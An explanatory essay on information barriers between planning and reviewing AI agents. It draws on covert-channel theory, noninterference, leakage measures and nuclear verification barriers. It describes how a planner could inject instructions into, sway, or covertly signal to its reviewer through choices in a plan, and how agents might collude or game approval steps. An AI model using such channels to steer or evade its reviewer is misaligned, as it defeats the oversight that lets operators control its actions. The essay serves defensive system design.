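# Information barriers between planning and reviewing AI agents, and covert channels through the structure of plans

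## Why separate the agent that plans from the agent that reviews?

An information barrier between AI agents is an enforced limit on what one part of a system can learn from another. The need for a barrier arises when one agent, the planner, proposes a sequence of actions and another, the reviewer, approves the plan, rejects it or returns it for changes before anything happens. Designers who trust the planner less than the reviewer will want the plan to convey only what the review needs. This is hard to ensure because a planner can usually write the same plan in many ways, and its choice among them can itself convey information. Computer scientists call such a path for information, which the designers did not intend or permit, a covert channel. The term comes from Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which discusses how to run a program without letting it pass on what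 it has learned.

### Agents and their plans

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. It becomes an agent when other software lets that text trigger actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an application gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. Tools are functions, such as a flight search or an email sender. The model responds with either ordinary prose or a request to call a tool. The application decides whether to run the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Since the model never runs anything itself, a reviewer can always be placed between its request and the action.

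Some agents choose each tool call only after they have the result of the last one, while others write out the whole sequence first. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ), in which every action is a concrete call to one of the agent's tools. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that a plan can be written as a numbered list in plain English, a JSON object (a text format made of named fields and their values) or a graph of which steps depend on which. Designers who want a machine to read the plan usually fix a schema, a formal description of the fields and values that an output may contain.

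A business trip will do as an example. An employee has to meet a client in Lisbon on 10 March, and the planner proposes five steps:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book flight | Manchester to Lisbon, 9 March, economy | Arrives the evening before the meeting |
| 2 | Book hotel | Two nights, €140 a night | Ten minutes' walk from the client |
| 3 | Book taxi | Airport to hotel, 9 March | Late arrival |
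| 4 | Book flight | Lisbon to Manchester, 11 March, economy | First direct flight after the meeting |
| 5 | Send itinerary | To the employee's manager | Company rule |

The company allows only economy class on short flights, caps hotels at €160 a night and requires that the manager get a copy of the itinerary. The reviewer checks the plan against these rules.

An ordinary program can do much of that checking, such as comparing 140 with 160. In *CamAgent* (2026), a system that answers questions about wildlife photographs, the planner returns an ordered list of tool calls, and local software checks their names, arguments, dependencies, privacy constraints and call budgets before any of them runs. The software can reject a call but never rewrites the plan. *Soteria* (2026) goes further, using an automated verifier to prove that every call in a plan meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan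 cannot get stuck partway, and that every possible run obeys the policy.

But a rule such as "the trip must serve a business purpose" can't be checked with arithmetic, so designers turn to a person or a second language model. The model reviewer in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) has instructions to check, among other things, that each step names a concrete tool with concrete arguments and that later steps use outputs that earlier steps actually produce. Most of the problems discussed below arise with reviewers of this kind, because they interpret language and can pick up more from a plan than the facts it states.

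### Why the reviewer is a separate component

Letting the planner check its own work does little to guard against any of the four causes of dangerous actions listed in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the approval system in the company's coding agent. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would have approved. It may make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a private one. It may follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page it reads. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said at the time it did not see in practice. A planner that has misread the request will probably misread it again when it checks the plan, and one that has fallen for planted instructions will still be under their influence.

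OpenAI splits the roles in its coding agent, Codex, because training optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run, and a separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve.

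The trusted component often can't do the planning as well, either because it wouldn't plan well enough or because planning would undermine what makes it trustworthy. Planning usually calls for the most capable model available, as Del Rosario and colleagues note, whereas the checker can be a person, a small rule-based system or another model. Planning also requires reading outside material, such as a hotel's web page, which may contain anything.

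Google built its browser agent around this last point. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the planner reads unvetted web pages and is therefore inherently vulnerable to whatever they contain. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about each proposed action, with none of the unfiltered web content, and approves or vetoes the action. Chrome's critic and OpenAI's reviewer both judge single actions as they come up, while the trip's reviewer judges five steps at once, but the division of roles is the same. "Trusted" in such a design means that the designers rely on a component's judgement because it is simpler, better tested or less exposed. The trusted model need not be more honest than the planner, and the two may be closely related. Using a simpler reviewer also has a drawback, since Trębacz and colleagues found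 that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

In August 2026 Anthropic made its model reviewer the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be smaller in real work, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had little to lose in a throwaway environment. It is still large, and it explains why companies are handing the reviewer's job to a model.

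Separation of duty is much older than AI. It is the rule that no one party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation, so the clerk who enters an invoice does not sign the cheque. In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that computer systems could use a lock with two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or betrayal could open it. By 1975 this was a standard design principle of computer protection, called "separation of privilege". In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duty a central requirement of their security model for commercial systems, where fraud and error are a greater worry than leaked secrets. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the rule to language-model agents and links it to its modern official form, control AC-5 in the US government's catalogue of security controls.

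Jing also repeats a warning from an industry analysis: a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can in effect do so by routing requests through one another. Separation of duty has long had this weakness, since it offers no protection if the two parties collude. In an office, collusion is risky because one person has to approach the other and either may talk. Two software components face no such obstacle unless someone builds one, and they may be copies of the same model. Jing's own design does not address collusion between agents. An information barrier is an attempt to provide some of the independence that human caution provides in offices.

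### What a plan can do to its reviewer

Suppose the trip's reviewer is a language model. First, the plan can *inform* it. The reviewer reads that the hotel costs €140 a night and compares this with the cap. The price may be false, which is a reason to check it independently, but the plan has passed on only the kind of information the system's designers intended.

The plan can also carry instructions to the reviewer. Suppose the hotel's web page contains a command addressed to any AI that reads it, and the planner copies the command into the "reason" box of step 2. The reviewer may obey it. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in its input as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then behave as if a firm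 boundary separated them, although current language models enforce no such boundary. Chrome's critic gets no web content, so Parker says that the web cannot poison it *directly*. But if any of the planner's wording reaches the reviewer, web content can still influence it indirectly through the plan.

A plan can also sway the reviewer through its presentation, without giving orders and perhaps without saying anything false. For example, it might justify booking the hotel at €175 by saying that the client is important and the manager has been flexible before. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored the prose and the tool results, which it had also withheld, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. This is consistent with framing having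 an effect but doesn't prove it, because the test restored both kinds of text together and a longer transcript is harder to read anyway. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Finally, the plan can *signal*. The rules leave some choices open, such as which of several equally suitable hotels to book, or whether to list the taxi before the hotel. These choices normally mean nothing, but if the planner and reviewer agree on what a given choice means, however that agreement arose, the choice carries a message. Every statement in the plan can still be true and its tone neutral, so an auditor who does not know what the choices mean will see only an ordinary plan for a trip to Lisbon.

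Only signalling is strictly a covert channel. Instructing and swaying work through the plain meaning of the words, so any attentive human could notice them. A barrier still has to deal with all three, because a measure against one may do little about another. Deleting the "reason" column would remove most of the planner's room to instruct or sway the reviewer, but the planner could still signal just as freely through its choice of hotel. The deletion would also remove information the reviewer may need. Anthropic accepts a similar loss. Its reviewer doesn't see tool results, so it cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it wants to cancel or made it up.

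### Bits, and the way back

In engineering, a channel is anything through which a change at one end can make a difference at the other. The information it carries is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so a planner choosing among eight equally suitable hotels can convey three bits. A free-text reason of twenty words, each picked at will from a list of a thousand, could hold about 200 bits. Real sentences are much less free than that, but they can still carry far more than three bits. A schema that replaces the sentence with a choice from a short list sharply reduces this capacity, though it reaches zero only if a single value is possible. Even a small capacity can be unsafe, since the reviewer's whole decision may come down to one yes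 or no.

Information also travels from the reviewer to the planner. An approval or rejection carries at most one bit, and a third option, returning the plan for changes, raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits. Verdicts carry less information in everyday use. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer approves around 99% of what it receives, so each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. A planner could learn more from each verdict by choosing its proposals for that purpose.

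In practice, the reviewer sends back more than a verdict. Chrome's critic returns feedback so that the planner can try again. OpenAI's reviewer gives a rationale, and Codex then finds an acceptable way forward in more than half of cases, which is a good reason to give one. However, the planner can also learn something from the rationale about how the reviewer decides. Both OpenAI and Anthropic stop an agent after repeated denials. Anthropic's original design set the limits at three in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

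The return path can leak facts as well as habits. Suppose the trip's reviewer knows how much is left in the department's travel budget, and the planner should not. The reply "Rejected: €60 over the remaining budget" is helpful, but it also lets the planner calculate the remaining budget by subtracting €60 from the cost of its plan.

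## What would it mean for an information barrier to hold?

The reviewer that revealed the travel budget didn't break any rule about who may write to whom. A definition of an information barrier therefore has to cover what one component can learn from another by any route. The strictest such definition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982.

### Noninterference

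One component is noninterfering with another if nothing it does makes any difference to what the other sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, expresses this as a comparison between two runs of the same machine. In the first run, the machine starts in state s₀ and its components perform a sequence of actions α. The second run leaves out every action by a component that must not affect the observer, v. This shortened sequence is purge(α, v). The machine is secure if v can't tell the two runs apart:

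output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

Here run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after α, *a* is any action by v, and the output is whatever v gets back. Rushby describes *a* as an experiment that v performs to learn about what happened earlier. The equation has to hold for every sequence α and every action *a*.

This definition does not require a list of covert channels in advance, because any path the model represents will show up as a difference between the two runs. Earlier definitions of security specified who could read and write which files, and Rushby notes that a system could satisfy such rules literally while being obviously insecure.

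Now let v be the trip's reviewer, and suppose we purge the planner's actions. In the first run the planner submits five steps for a trip to Lisbon, and in the second it submits nothing. Noninterference requires the reviewer to see the same thing both times, so it can't see the plan at all, and its verdict can't depend on the plan's contents. Many ordinary programs violate noninterference because their output depends on secrets. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* gives the examples of a program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries and one that checks passwords, since even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong.

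A narrower version is compatible with review. It tests whether the reviewer's view changes when a particular secret is varied, rather than when the planner's actions are deleted. Suppose the planner can open the employee's medical file. The plan would be noninterfering with respect to that file if the reviewer saw the same plan whatever the file contained. The simplest way to guarantee this is to keep the file from the planner. But if the planner needs the file, say to book a seat with wheelchair access, the plan has to depend on what the file contains, so noninterference can't be guaranteed.

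### A route through a filter

Rushby's main example, a device that encrypts messages for a network, has the same difficulty. Messages arrive in plain text on one side, called Red, and leave from the other, called Black. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit. The header goes through a separate bypass because it has to stay readable for the network to deliver the message. Black can't be independent of Red, because all its data comes from Red. The designers want Red to affect Black *only* through the encryption unit or the bypass.

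With a filter between the planner and the reviewer, the requirement has the same shape:

```
planner ────► filter ────► reviewer
```

The planner may affect the filter and the filter may affect the reviewer, but the planner may not affect the reviewer directly. Such a policy is intransitive, because permission for the two steps does not imply permission for the direct one. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can't express policies like this, although they at first thought it could, because it purges the planner's actions whether or not the filter has handled them. Rushby adopts a repair found by J. Haigh and W. Young, which purges only those planner actions that no filter action follows. The reviewer may then react to a plan that the filter has passed on, but a note the planner writes in a shared file must make no difference to what the reviewer sees until the filter next acts.

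Rushby also proved a theorem, with a computer checking the proof, that lets engineers test this property one action at a time. It has three conditions:

- What the reviewer gets back depends only on the part of the system that it can see.
- An action by the planner leaves that part unchanged.
- When any component acts, the change in the reviewer's view depends only on what that component and the reviewer could already see.

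If the system's state is a set of storage locations and its access controls work as intended, these conditions reduce to one rule. If one component can write to a location that another can read, the policy must allow the first to affect the second. Under this rule, the planner and reviewer could not share a scratchpad, a memory or a log. The model represents the order of actions but not their timing, so it doesn't cover timing channels, which are part of Lampson's confinement problem.

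The reviewer's replies can also go back through the filter, which could cut "Rejected: €60 over the remaining budget" down to "Rejected".

The policy doesn't settle what the filter should remove, which Rushby calls "a separate problem". A filter that copied out every plan word for word would satisfy the policy, and the planner could still signal by listing the taxi before the hotel. Once the filter has acted, the definition sets no limit on how much the reviewer may learn about what the planner did before. The definition is useful because it requires everything to pass through one small program that designers can study closely, but the rules that program follows have to provide the protection against signalling.

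### What the filter may release

Declassification is the deliberate, limited release of information across a barrier. Sabelfeld and Sands sort the many published definitions of safe release along four dimensions, and a filter for plans needs a rule on each:

| Dimension | What the rule settles | Possible rule for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| What | Which part of the information gets out | Tools, dates and prices, but no reasons |
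| Who | Who controls the release | The filter's code, which the planner cannot change |
| Where | At which point in the system it happens | Only at the filter's output |
| When | At what time, or after what event | Once for each request the employee makes |

Intransitive noninterference restricts *where* information may be released. A rule that works well on one dimension can still leave another uncontrolled. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record at most four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. Because the rule doesn't control who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and assemble the whole number.

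The *what* dimension has a precise meaning. Suppose a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. The program is safe if any two odd secrets give the same visible result, and so do any two even ones. The test depends on which secrets an observer can tell apart, not on the form of the output. A policy that permits releasing a scrambled version of a secret therefore also permits releasing the secret itself, provided no two secrets scramble to the same thing. Similarly, a filter that replaced each hotel's name with its own code number would preserve every distinction between hotels, so a planner could signal with the codes as easily as with the names.

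The credit card attack works because the attacker can influence what is released. *Robust declassification*, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed, rules this out by requiring that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches. They were considering an outsider trying to extract secrets, whereas a planner that signals is an insider sending information through the barrier. The requirement is useful in both cases because it concerns whether an untrusted party can change what gets out.

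A filter for plans can't fully meet this requirement, because the planner's job is to choose the hotel and the reviewer has to know which one it chose. A later, weaker version, called qualified robustness, lets designers *endorse* particular pieces of untrusted data, meaning they accept the attacker's influence over them. Designers could endorse the choice of hotel but not the order of the steps. However, Sabelfeld and Sands find that qualified robustness fails one of their tests for a sound definition, which is that a permitted release must not mask other leaks. This weakness matters here because a planner could hide a signal in a legitimate choice of hotel.

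Some software for language-model agents already includes controlled release. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that labels data by sensitivity and trustworthiness. When an agent wants to send certain sensitive data to a destination that lacks clearance, a person has to approve the release. The approval covers one exact message from one agent to one destination, and it works only once. The labels stay on the data when one agent hands them to another, so an agent can't avoid the rule by sending the data through a helper. Approval also doesn't make untrustworthy data trustworthy. This is a tight rule on all four dimensions, and it would stop the credit card attack unless the person approved each new request. It can't stop an agent from signalling through the wording of a message, because a person who approves the exact wording also approves whatever it signals.

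### How much gets through

Since the filter has to release something that the planner can steer, designers need a measure of how much the reviewer could learn from it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed one in 2009, based on the chance of guessing a secret in a single try. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a lecture that reproduces Smith's definitions, calls this chance the secret's vulnerability. The best guess is the likeliest value, so for a secret X

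V(X) = maxₓ P(X = x)

An observer who has seen an output Y will guess the likeliest value given that output. Averaged over all the outputs, the chance of being right is

V(X|Y) = Σ P(Y = y) · maxₓ P(X = x | Y = y), summed over every output y

Min-entropy is log₂(1/V), which converts the chance into bits. The leakage is the amount by which min-entropy falls when the observer sees the output, and this works out as

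leakage = log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

One bit of leakage therefore means that the chance of a correct guess has doubled.

In a deterministic system, each secret always gives the same output, so the outputs sort the possible secrets into groups. The observer sees which group the secret is in and guesses its most likely member. V(X|Y) is the sum of these members' prior probabilities, each of which is at most V(X). With *n* possible outputs, V(X|Y) is therefore at most *n* times V(X), and the leakage is at most log₂ *n* bits. It is exactly log₂ *n* if all the secrets are equally likely and every output can occur. The same limit holds for systems that make random choices, as language models usually do, because an output that a secret produces only some of the time can't add more to the sum than one it always produces.

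Suppose the trip belongs to one of 16 confidential projects. The planner knows which one, but the reviewer considers all 16 equally likely. The filter releases a single field with four possible values. Seeing the field raises the reviewer's chance of guessing the project from 1 in 16 to at most 4 in 16, so the field leaks at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and at least two of the original four bits of uncertainty remain. To apply this to a whole plan, designers have to count every plan the schema allows.

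The calculation gives an average, which can hide bad cases. If four projects share each value of the field, the reviewer always has a one in four chance of guessing the project. If 13 projects share one value and the other three projects each have their own, the average chance is still 13/16 × 1/13 + 3/16 × 1 = 4/16, but the reviewer learns the project for certain 3 times in 16.

The limit also applies to each plan separately. Two plans for the same project offer 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which is enough to identify the project outright. A limit in bits therefore also requires a limit on the number of plans, including those the reviewer sends back for changes.

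Smith preferred min-entropy to the more familiar Shannon entropy, the kind of average behind the 0.08 bits per verdict calculated for OpenAI's reviewer. Suppose two programs each hold a random 64-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. The first is more dangerous because it reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the whole secret. Min-entropy reflects this danger much better than Shannon entropy does. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second, while Shannon leakage is about 8.2 bits and 9, which makes the first program look slightly safer.

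Shannon averages also depend on how likely each secret is initially. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a login check on a random 64-bit password, which leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If the attempt were as likely to be right as wrong, the same check would leak a full bit. Designers who don't trust the planner can't assume favourable probabilities, so they should use the capacity, which is the maximum leakage over all initial probabilities. A theorem cited in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) shows that min-entropy capacity is at least as high as the capacity under any scoring that allows the observer several guesses or gives credit for a near miss.

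However, the number of bits leaked doesn't measure the harm. One leaked bit raises the chance of guessing a 64-bit password from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 2 in 2⁶⁴, which hardly matters, but it reveals all of a secret with two equally likely values.

### Barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have been building physical information barriers since the late 1980s for two parties that each expect the other to cheat. The host, a state that agrees to dismantle a warhead, has to convince inspectors that the object in front of them is a real warhead, because it could otherwise dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. Measuring the object's radiation would help inspectors check this but would also reveal how the warhead is built. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of such leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more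 than fifty years.

The usual proposal is a sealed device that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two ways for the device to decide. It can check agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. Or it can compare the object with a template, a measurement of a reference warhead, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile while inspectors watched. For a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers built a system that measured six attributes. Six pass or fail results have 64 possible combinations, so by Smith's limit they could leak at most 6 bits about the warhead.

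The rules can also leak information. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the list of attributes may itself be sensitive, because attributes have to describe real warheads. Using a template avoids this, but someone then has to safely store a full measurement of a real warhead.

The most persistent problem has been getting both sides to trust the device. *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, sets two criteria: the device must release no classified information, and the inspectors must be convinced that what it shows accurately represents what it measured. The host needs to rule out hidden channels that leak the design, and the inspectors need to rule out a hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass. Each side therefore wants to examine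 the device, but each examination is a chance to tamper with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that the host's checks may involve intrusive access to the equipment, perhaps with no inspector in the room. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that after thirty years of work no device had satisfied both sides.

They blamed the electronics, because nobody can fully check a modern chip. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor has only 4,237 transistors. People have mapped that processor in full, and its designers could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had imagined. The machine sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with a template. In tests with weak radioactive sources, it distinguished a valid object from a slightly different one in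 two to three minutes.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, used no digital electronics in their barrier. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. The raw signal reaches only 15 of them. A pulse of neutrons passes through the object, and the circuit counts those that arrive in two short time windows. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs the neutrons that would arrive in one window but not those in the other. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake, a difference of six times the statistical uncertainty.

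Inspectors see the counts themselves, which could still reveal something about the warhead. The design therefore adds a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in front of the object, so that inspectors can compare two objects without working out what either contains. Kowitt and colleagues stress that the circuit only restricts what gets out, and that the foil hides the warhead's properties. Similarly, a filter that limits a field in a plan to four values restricts what the planner can convey, but does not hide what the planner conveys with those values.

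To guard against doctored equipment, the inspectors could supply *n* copies and let the host take apart all but two. If exactly two copies were doctored, the host would miss both with probability 2/[n(n − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten copies. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out a certification procedure, and the detector, power supply and cables also need checking. No state has yet verified the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

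A company that runs both the planner and the reviewer has an easier task, since it can inspect the filter at any time. But Kowitt and colleagues observe that a barrier shifts the problem of trust onto the barrier itself, and this applies to agents too. If the filter is a language model, it will be as hard to check as a modern chip, and a planner may be able to influence it with planted instructions. A short program that copies a few permitted fields is easier to check, more like the 15 parts that carry the raw signal. The second Los Alamos criterion also matters. If the filter removes part of a plan before review, the system must not then carry out the original, because the reviewer would have approved a different plan.

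A pass or fail result leaks so little because the device has already made the judgement. A filter could likewise check the hotel cap and report only that €140 is within it. But a filter that decided whether a trip serves a business purpose, as the rules require, would be taking over the reviewer's job, so the reviewer has to see enough of the plan to judge that itself.

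## What did research on isolated computers learn about covert channels?

The reviewer needs a plan to judge, and the planner can hide information in that plan. Computer scientists faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when they asked how to let an untrusted program work on confidential data without leaking it. In fifty years of work on that question, researchers have established some firm results and conceded that they couldn't solve some parts of the problem. Both the results and the unsolved parts are relevant to planners and reviewers.

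### The confinement problem

Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program might do its job badly, or it might pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can notice wrong results and complain, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is to run any program, even one written to escape, so that it cannot leak data. Lampson accepted that some programs would stop working when confined.

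Lampson collected six examples of leaks, which use three kinds of channel. *Storage* channels use anything the system keeps that the service can change and another program can read, including files and less obvious facts such as whether a file is in use. *Legitimate* channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which has to go to the service's owner and whose amounts the service can influence. *Covert* channels, in Lampson's narrow sense, are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as a busy program slowing down everything else on the computer.

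Later writers changed the definitions, and most now count storage channels as covert too. Lampson's classification is still useful here because a plan is the closest thing an agent system has to his example of a bill. The reviewer has to receive the plan, and a program that nobody fully trusts decides much of its content. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut their capacity to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

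To prevent leaks, a confined program must keep no memory from one run to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough, but Lampson rejected this total isolation as impractical because the program could not even ask the operating system to open a file. A looser rule lets the confined program call others, provided that each is either trusted or also confined. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its developers have to find and block every leak that runs through it.

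For the bill, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. Companies already buy things this way with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer or a trusted intermediary works out the bill, and the vendor can refuse the job. The same rule applies to a program's side effects, where the operating system enforces it by slowing the program down or generating needless disk activity. Masking would work for some of a travel plan. A trusted program could look up the hotel's price so that the planner never writes it, but masking would not work for the choice of hotel because the planner has to make it.

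Lampson also mentioned a less demanding alternative: tolerating some leakage but limiting it. Most later work took this approach, partly because Lampson's argument depended on a complete list of channels. Lampson conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

In 1975 Steven Lipner replied that an operating system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency by enforcing the rules for classified documents. Closing the remaining channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance, and the difficulty was hiding real time. A system could show each program a virtual time that depended only on that program's activity, but users could still judge time from outside the computer.

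One of Lipner's rules, the "high water mark", gives any new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that this rule can introduce a new channel while closing others, because a new file's label reveals something about what the program has read. Similarly, if a filter between planner and reviewer marked the plans it had altered, the planner could send information to the reviewer by influencing which plans were marked.

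### Finding the channels

Government standards later settled on two kinds of covert channel. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines both. It is a chapter of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, which became a department standard in 1985. In a storage channel, one process (a running program) directly or indirectly writes to a storage location and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of the computer so that another detects a change in response time.

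Both kinds of channel can exist in a system with no mistakes in it. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, gives an example from Unix, which refuses to delete a folder that isn't empty. On a computer that separates secret from unclassified work, this refusal can reveal to an unclassified process that a secret file exists. The refusal is documented behaviour, and other programs may rely on it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* also describes such channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Gligor's simplest timing example is two programs that take turns on one processor, so that how long each waits depends on how long the other runs.

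Gligor sees no fundamental difference between the two kinds, since a storage channel becomes a timing channel if its users coordinate by watching a clock. It matters more to designers whether a channel depends on how a particular system is built. They could remove the folder channel by changing how Unix deletes folders, though this might break existing programs. The processor channel will appear in any system whose programs share a processor, whatever its security rules.

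Until the early 1980s, people mostly found channels by thinking hard. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), offered something more systematic. The analyst lists every attribute of every shared resource, such as a file's size or whether it is locked, and marks which operations can modify it (M) and which can reference it, meaning learn something about it (R). Here is a simplified version for a planner and a reviewer that run on the same computer, with one column for each process in place of Kemmerer's column for each operation:

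| Attribute | Planner | Reviewer | Candidate channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the travel policy | R | R | None, because neither can change it |
| Whether the policy file is locked | R, M | R | Planner to reviewer |
| Free space on the disk | R, M | R, M | Both directions |
| Wait for the processor | R, M | R, M | Both directions, if both have a clock |
| Reviewer's private log | – | R, M | None, because the planner has no access |

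A storage channel needs an attribute that both processes can reach, a way for the sender to change it, and a way for the receiver to detect the change. A timing channel also needs a shared attribute, along with a clock and a way for the sender to affect how long the receiver takes to notice a change. In both cases, the processes also need a way to start and stay synchronized. The matrix quickly eliminates attributes that fail the other tests, but deciding whether the processes could coordinate takes, in Kemmerer's words, "imagination and insight".

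Some routes pass through several attributes. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads only that list. The matrix at first shows no connection between the second operation and the passwords. When one operation reads something that another has changed, Kemmerer adds an indirect reference to whatever the other operation read, and repeats this until no new entries appear. The analyst must then check whether the list reveals anything about anyone's password.

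An analyst can build the matrix from an English description, a formal specification or the program code. A matrix built from the description can't reveal every channel, because some arise only when programmers fill in the details. Kemmerer said the method would give more assurance, but he didn't guarantee that it would find every channel. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) compared the strengths and weaknesses of the matrix and a version of noninterference by applying them to the design of a real secure computer, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target.

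The method has an important limit for plan review, because Kemmerer sets aside any channel between processes that may communicate directly, reasonably assuming that they don't need it. A planner may communicate with its reviewer through the plan, so a matrix would help designers find shared locks and disks but wouldn't cover the plan itself. Gligor similarly argues that when a system lets programs release information freely, it isn't meaningful to ask how those programs might use covert channels. By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to worry about covert signals through disk space while the plan has a free-text box for reasons.

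Most of this literature is about leaked secrets, but Gligor also considers covert channels that let an attacker influence a trusted program. In one example, an accounts program that prints cheques contains hidden malicious code. The system forbids less trusted users from giving the program instructions, but one of them signals the hidden code through a covert channel and so controls which cheques it prints. This is closer to the concern about planners, which is often less about leaking secrets to the reviewer than about steering its verdict. The attack also requires a receiver that is ready to respond, since an honest accounts program would have ignored the signal.

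### How much leakage is acceptable?

A thorough search usually finds more covert channels than designers can practically remove, so they need to know how serious each one is. Millen (1987) observed that the early mathematical models showed only whether information flowed, however small the amount, and connected them to Claude Shannon's theory of communication so that designers could calculate the rate of flow.

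For simple cases, Gligor gives a formula that needs only a stopwatch and some arithmetic. If it takes an average time T_s to set a shared value, T_r to read it (including any preparation for the next reading), and T_cs to switch from one process to the other, the maximum rate is about

B = 1 / (T_s + T_r + 2T_cs)

when each exchange carries one bit. Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with security levels, had a channel through an internal table that could fill up. On an IBM personal computer of the late 1980s the times were 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds, which gives 47 bits per second. The folder channel on the same machine needed about 1.75 seconds for each bit, or 0.57 bits per second. Millen's more exact method gave similar answers, 47.6 and 0.51.

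Are these rates high? *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gave developers something to compare them with:

| Maximum rate | Guidance in the Orange Book |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | "High", and out of place in a system that anyone calls secure |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Sometimes impractical to eliminate, but administrators should be able to audit use |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments, with auditing wherever possible |
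| Under 0.1 bits per second | No recommendation to audit |

The figure of 100 came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could print it. The lower limits reflect a tradeoff with performance, because slowing a channel often slows legitimate users too. Gligor admits that no specific policy justifies the numbers, and gives two examples in which they are misleading.

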